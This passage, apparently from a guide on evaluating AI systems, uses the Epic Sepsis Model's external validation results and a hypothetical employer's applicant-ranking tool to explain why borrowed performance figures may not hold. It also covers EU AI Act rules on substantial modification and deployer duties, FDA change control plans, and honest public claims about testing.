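The Epic Sepsis Model, which warns hospitals that a patient may be developing sepsis, shows that a developer's performance figures may not hold elsewhere. Epic Systems, which makes hospital record software, released the first version in 2018. The company reported an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 0.76 to 0.83. AUROC is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than a randomly chosen patient without it, so guessing would give 0.5.

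Researchers at the University of Michigan published their own evaluation of the model in 2021. They used the records of 27,697 patients from between December 2018 and October 2019 and found an AUROC of 0.63. The model missed two-thirds of the 2,552 sepsis cases, and it identified only 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not treated with antibiotics in time.

Much of the gap arose because Epic and the researchers measured different things. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The researchers used a definition closer to that of American health authorities and excluded scores produced after a clinician had intervened. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis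 was not wrong, but that its definition was not the clinically meaningful one. A hospital wants a warning before its doctors notice sepsis, and Epic's figures did not measure how well the tool provided one.

The first version also did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more people with several conditions, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three studies and found an average AUROC of 0.65. It attributed 99.7% of the variation between results to real differences rather than chance, so the average is a poor guide to any particular hospital.

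These results are now history for hospitals that have moved to the second version, which Epic released in 2022. It uses a different kind of model, and hospitals can adjust it to their own past records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, studied 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems:

| Health system | AUROC, second version | Alert threshold that catches 60% of cases | Alerts that were correct |
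|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

Epic had reported 0.83 to 0.86, so this time its figures were roughly right. The second version also scored higher than the first at all four sites, where the first scored between 0.65 and 0.84. However, the settings did not transfer between sites. With Emory's threshold of 37, Michigan would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases.

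Even at one site, the result depended on the measure. Wong and colleagues got 0.82 for Michigan when they counted each hospital visit once, and 0.75 when they judged every score by whether sepsis followed within four hours. They also had to leave out 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases, because the model cannot make reliable predictions in the first hour without a blood count. All four systems had adjusted the model to their own patients, so the study cannot show how it performs without that adjustment. Wong and colleagues did not examine whether the model saved lives.

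In August 2025, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the first version. They cannot rely on the newer results, although the product has almost the same name.

Some models do perform well at new sites. Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025) tested Sepsis Watch, which Duke Health developed, on 205,005 visits at another health system's emergency departments, where its AUROC ranged from 0.906 to 0.960. A hospital considering either product would still need a local test, because it could not have told from the developers' figures alone which one would perform well elsewhere.

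### Applying the tests to four documents

The provider of the ranking tool might send the employer a declaration of conformity (once it has completed the EU procedure), an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, a test report and the system card for the language model inside the tool.

| Document | Same system? | Same purpose? | Similar people and conditions? | Relevant requirement? | Question left to the employer |
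|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration of conformity | If it identifies the version on offer | If the employer keeps to the stated purpose | Unknown | Partly, since the provider chose the pass marks | Are those pass marks good enough for our vacancies? |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | No, it covers a management system | Only if the scope includes this tool | Not examined | Partly, since it concerns how the provider manages AI | What did the provider's procedures find in this tool? |
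| Provider's test report | If the version and settings match | If the task matches | Often different jobs or languages | Depends on the measure | Would our applications give the same result? |
| System card | No, it covers the model without the provider's instructions | Rarely | Rarely | Mostly no, since it concentrates on severe risks | How does the model behave inside this tool? |

None of these documents is likely to contain results for people like the employer's applicants, so a second certificate or a longer system card would not provide those results. The test report comes closest to doing so, and the provider could make it much more useful by separating the results by language and type of job and listing the settings it used.

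Another customer's trial may be better evidence than any of the four. If a warehouse operator in Łódź has trialled the same version on Polish applications, its result would probably pass most of the tests. The employer would still want to see the figures and ask who chose the pass marks.

### When a change requires a new check

Article 43 of the EU's AI Act requires a new conformity assessment for a high-risk system after a "substantial modification", even if only the current deployer will keep using the modified system.

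Schnurr explains that a modification is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial assessment, and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or changes the purpose the provider assessed. The European Commission's *Recital 128* gives a change of operating system or software architecture as an example.

Article 43(4) has an exception for systems that continue to learn in use. Changes to such a system are not substantial if the provider determined them in advance and recorded them in its technical documentation. For example, if the ranking tool adjusted itself after every hiring decision, the provider could state how much the tool's accuracy may change before someone must intervene.

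A provider therefore has a reason to describe future changes broadly in its first assessment, and Schnurr calls this a strategic choice. For recruitment tools, no notified body reviews that description, and the provider initially decides whether a later change fits it. The employer can ask the provider for the list of planned changes and the limits on each.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which reviews many medical devices before sale, has a more developed arrangement. Congress gave it explicit power in December 2022 to authorise "predetermined change control plans", and the FDA issued final guidance on these plans for AI software two years later. The guidance recommends three parts:

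- a description of the planned modifications
- a protocol for developing, testing and introducing them
- an assessment of their benefits and risks

After the FDA authorises a device with its plan, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without a new application, as long as it follows the protocol. For software that detects strokes on brain scans, a plan might allow retraining on images from new scanners, provided the new version detects at least as many strokes in a fixed set of scans. Using the software to detect tumours would fall outside that plan. The main advantage over the AI Act's procedure for recruitment tools is that an outside authority examines the limits before the manufacturer uses them.

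When a substantial modification requires a new assessment, the provider need not repeat every test. Schnurr points to the Commission's guide to EU product rules, which allows manufacturers to reuse tests of aspects the change did not affect.

Small updates are harder to deal with because their effects can add up without any single update looking important. If each monthly update independently replaces 3% of the people on a typical shortlist, only about 69% of the original shortlist remains after 12 updates (0.97^12). The provider should therefore compare each new version with the one it originally assessed, as well as with the previous month's.

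Schnurr wants routine updates to stay outside the substantial modification rules, and suggests periodic reassessment as a possible safeguard against this kind of drift. Companies including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft supported or contributed to the research series and would benefit from light rules, though the paper states that it is academically independent. The proposal is still sensible, because a provider that had to reassess the whole tool after every repair might put off repairing it.

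Outside the law on conformity assessment, Brundage and colleagues warn that audit findings can become misleading within days or weeks. They want audit reports to state their assumptions, and findings to lapse automatically when an important assumption fails. Auditors would review slow-changing matters such as governance periodically, carry out extra reviews after new releases or serious incidents, and monitor fast-changing parts automatically.

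A safety case can work in the same way. If the ambulance service's argument assumes that operators can see an alert while typing an address, and the screen layout changes, the service should stop relying on that part of the argument until someone has tested the new layout.

A result can also stop holding even if the system it concerns hasn't changed. Schnurr describes a hospital where one AI system estimates patients' risk before surgery, and a second uses that estimate to set the sensitivity of its ward alarms. An update makes the first system more accurate but changes what its scores mean, so the second may perform worse. The ranking tool could have the same problem if the employer's job portal began converting CVs to text differently.

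### When the provider replaces the language model

Suppose in mid-April 2027, three months into the employer's background trial, the provider gives 14 days' notice that it will replace the language model inside the ranking tool. The new model scores better on general benchmarks, but those scores do not show how it will rank forklift drivers.

The employer first asks what else will change, including the tool's instructions, its cut-off and the company that receives the CVs. If applicants' data will go to a new developer, the employer has to revisit its data protection impact assessment and its contract.

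The employer then rechecks the documents. The ISO/IEC 42001 certificate remains valid because the provider's management system is the same. The employer can ask for the test records that this management system should have produced for the new release. The old test report and system card describe a configuration the provider is about to withdraw. The new model's system card may list weaknesses worth testing.

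The employer then runs the 400 past applications from its first trial through both versions. It should run the old version twice, to see how much the shortlist varies by itself. Suppose three applications move on or off the shortlist between the two old runs, but 28 move when the new model takes over:

| | Old shortlist | Left | Joined | New shortlist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 30 | 5 | 11 | 36 |
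| Women | 21 | 9 | 3 | 15 |
| Total | 51 | 14 | 14 | 51 |

More than a quarter of the people on the shortlist are new, and the women's selection rate has fallen from 70% of the men's rate to about 42%. A report of how many people the tool shortlists would not show either change, because the total is the same.

Chance could still explain the fall. Nine women dropped off the list and three joined it. If each of these 12 moves were equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would occur about 15% of the time. But the result is worrying enough for recruiters to read the 12 women's applications without seeing the scores, and for the employer to ask the provider for larger tests.

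The change also leaves the background trial with too little data on either model. The employer expected about 2,500 applications in six months, half of them from women. The old model will have run for about three and a half months and the new one for two and a half, which gives about 730 and 520 women respectively. The trial needs 860, and combining the two periods would average the results of two different tools. If applications keep arriving at the same rate, the employer needs about four months of data on the new model, so it should move its decision from July to September.

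From 2 December 2027, the provider would also have to decide whether such a replacement is a substantial modification. Schnurr considers almost this case and leaves the answer open, because it depends on what the initial assessment provided for. The exception for systems that continue to learn seems a poor fit, because the provider replaces the model and the system does not adapt by itself. The provider could argue instead that it had planned the replacement, and this argument is much stronger if the initial assessment included tests that any new model must pass. A sentence reserving the right to change models should not be enough, because nobody could have assessed a model that did not yet exist.

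If the provider first sold the tool before December 2027, replacing the model might also count as a significant design change and end the exemption for older systems, so the provider has a reason to call the change minor.

The employer can use the contract to require notice of a new version, a month's access to both versions and the right to stay with the old one until it has finished comparing them. A small customer may not get all of this, particularly if the model's developer is about to withdraw the old model, but it can at least ask for the right to end the contract without a penalty.

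### The employer's duties, and how it can become a provider

The AI Act gives deployers of high-risk systems duties of their own. For the ranking tool they start on 2 December 2027, and a finished conformity assessment does not discharge them. Under Article 26, the employer must:

- follow the provider's instructions for use
- give the job of overseeing the tool to people with enough competence, training, authority and support
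- ensure that input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative for the tool's purpose
- monitor the tool, and suspend its use and alert others if it may present a serious risk
- keep the logs under its control, generally for at least six months
- tell applicants that it uses the tool in decisions about them

Steptoe's *Obligations for Deployers of High-risk AI systems* (2024) and Blue Note Logic's *Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems* set out most of these duties, and Taylor Wessing, a law firm, covers the duty to inform people. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, the employer must also inform its own staff and their representatives before using the tool on those staff, for example to choose whom to promote.

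The first and third duties make part of the reasoning about borrowed results legally binding. An employer that uses the tool for a purpose the instructions exclude, or gives it badly scanned CVs, may break the Act even if the provider did everything correctly.

A deployer that goes further can become a provider. The European Commission's *Article 25* lists three ways:

- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market.
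- It substantially modifies a high-risk system that remains high-risk.
- It changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that the system becomes high-risk.

For instance, an employer that renamed the ranking tool and offered it to its subsidiaries would have to take on the provider's obligations, although a contract can divide the work differently when a tool is rebranded.

In Schnurr's example of the second way, a retailer buys software that its provider assessed for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The HR department then uses it to choose employees for promotion, feeds it attendance records and performance reviews, and adds a feature that analyses candidates' videos. If the initial assessment did not anticipate these changes, they are likely to be a substantial modification, and the retailer becomes the provider of the modified system.

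It is less clear whether an assessment still covers the tool after smaller changes, such as the retailer using it for all its vacancies, retraining it on the past year's applications, or changing the scoring weights in the provider's settings menu. Each could alter who gets a job, but Schnurr finds no clear threshold in the Act. An employer planning such a change should ask the provider in writing whether the assessment covers it.

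An employer that becomes a provider has to carry out the conformity assessment and set up a quality management system, which few HR departments could manage. But the employer also gains better access to information. Since the 2026 amendment, Article 25 has specified that the original provider's help includes, where relevant, sufficient technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and targeted access for testing.

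### Assistants and agents without a fixed purpose

The ranking tool has a stated purpose, so the employer can compare its own use with the one the provider assessed. General-purpose assistants can draft letters, translate contracts or compare job applicants, and there is often no assessed use to compare against. Their providers cannot list every use, let alone test each one on the relevant people.

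Schnurr describes a company that gives all its employees an AI assistant. HR staff still rank candidates themselves, but they use the assistant to summarise CVs and sometimes to compare candidates' skills and experience. It is unclear whether this use makes the assistant a high-risk system and the company its provider. A low threshold would make many ordinary businesses providers, while a high one would let an employer avoid the rules by ranking candidates with a chatbot instead of buying a ranking tool.

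The deployer therefore has to define and test each use. The employer could allow the assistant to translate applications and summarise CVs, but forbid it to score or compare applicants, and then test each permitted use separately. If recruiters check 50 summaries and find no missing qualifications, the omission rate could still be as high as about 6% under the 3/*n* rule, so they should keep the original CV beside each summary.

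An employer that builds its own ranking tool on a general-purpose assistant clearly changes the assistant's purpose, so it becomes a provider. It may then be unable to get the documents it needs. Under Article 25, the original provider does not have to cooperate if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. Another paragraph requires companies that supply parts of a high-risk system to agree in writing on the information and help they will give, but Schnurr finds it unclear whether that duty still applies in such a case. The employer should therefore read the assistant's terms before building the tool.

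Agents, which plan and carry out tasks with little supervision, make this harder. If the employer asks an agent to "fill the warehouse vacancies", the agent might search the applications, choose ten people, invite them to interviews and draft rejections for the rest. It would then have ranked the applicants, although nobody decided to use it for that. Schnurr argues that Article 25 is not well suited to this situation because it assumes that someone changes the system's purpose deliberately. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the Commission's draft guidelines cover interconnected and agentic systems whose linked actions serve a high-risk purpose. That would help to classify the system, but would not settle who is responsible for it.

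Testing every course of action an agent could take is impractical. If it chooses one of ten tools at each of five steps, there are 100,000 possible sequences (10^5), before counting differences in what it reads or writes. The employer can reduce the problem by limiting what the agent can do. If the agent cannot access applications or message candidates, the employer does not have to predict every way it might misuse those abilities. The employer should repeat the assessment whenever someone gives the agent a new tool.

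### What an organisation can claim in public

After its trial, the employer may want to reassure applicants or its own board. How much it can properly claim depends on what it checked, and readers will often assume its claim covers more than it does.

| Claim about the ranking tool | Proper after an informal assessment? |
|---|---|
| "We tested this version on 400 past applications in January 2027" | Yes, with the main results and open questions |
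| "In our test, changing the applicant's name did not change the score" | Yes, if true, with the number and type of applications |
| "Assessed for bias" | Only with who assessed it, how, and what they found |
| "Independently assessed" | No, because the employer is a user of the tool |
| "Compliant with the AI Act" | No, because the trial did not examine the Act's requirements |
| "Certified" | No, because certification requires a third party |
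| "Free of bias" | No, because no trial can establish this |

"Assessed" is the most troublesome word because it can be true and still mislead. After a trial that failed to settle whether the tool treats women fairly, a notice with the words "assessed for bias" would leave most applicants thinking it had passed. An honest notice would state that the trial was too small to settle this, and that recruiters are deciding without seeing the rankings.

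The employer can say "meets our requirements" if it wrote down the requirements before the trial and publishes them. It can also truthfully say it has completed a data protection impact assessment, but should not present this as approval by the data protection authority.

A claim can also mislead by covering material that the product handles badly. In 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission took action against Workado, which advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. The commission alleged that the model behind the detector had been trained to classify only academic writing, and that in independent tests it was 53% accurate on general text.

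EU law also prohibits traders from telling consumers that a public or private body has approved a product when it has not, and from displaying a quality mark without authorisation. Job applicants are not usually consumers under these rules, so the employer's notice to them may not be covered. A false assurance could still weaken the employer's defence if a rejected applicant sued for discrimination.

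Public claims, like test results, need a version and a date because the system can change. If the provider replaces the language model in April, the employer should withdraw its statement about the January test or say that it concerns a version no longer in use.
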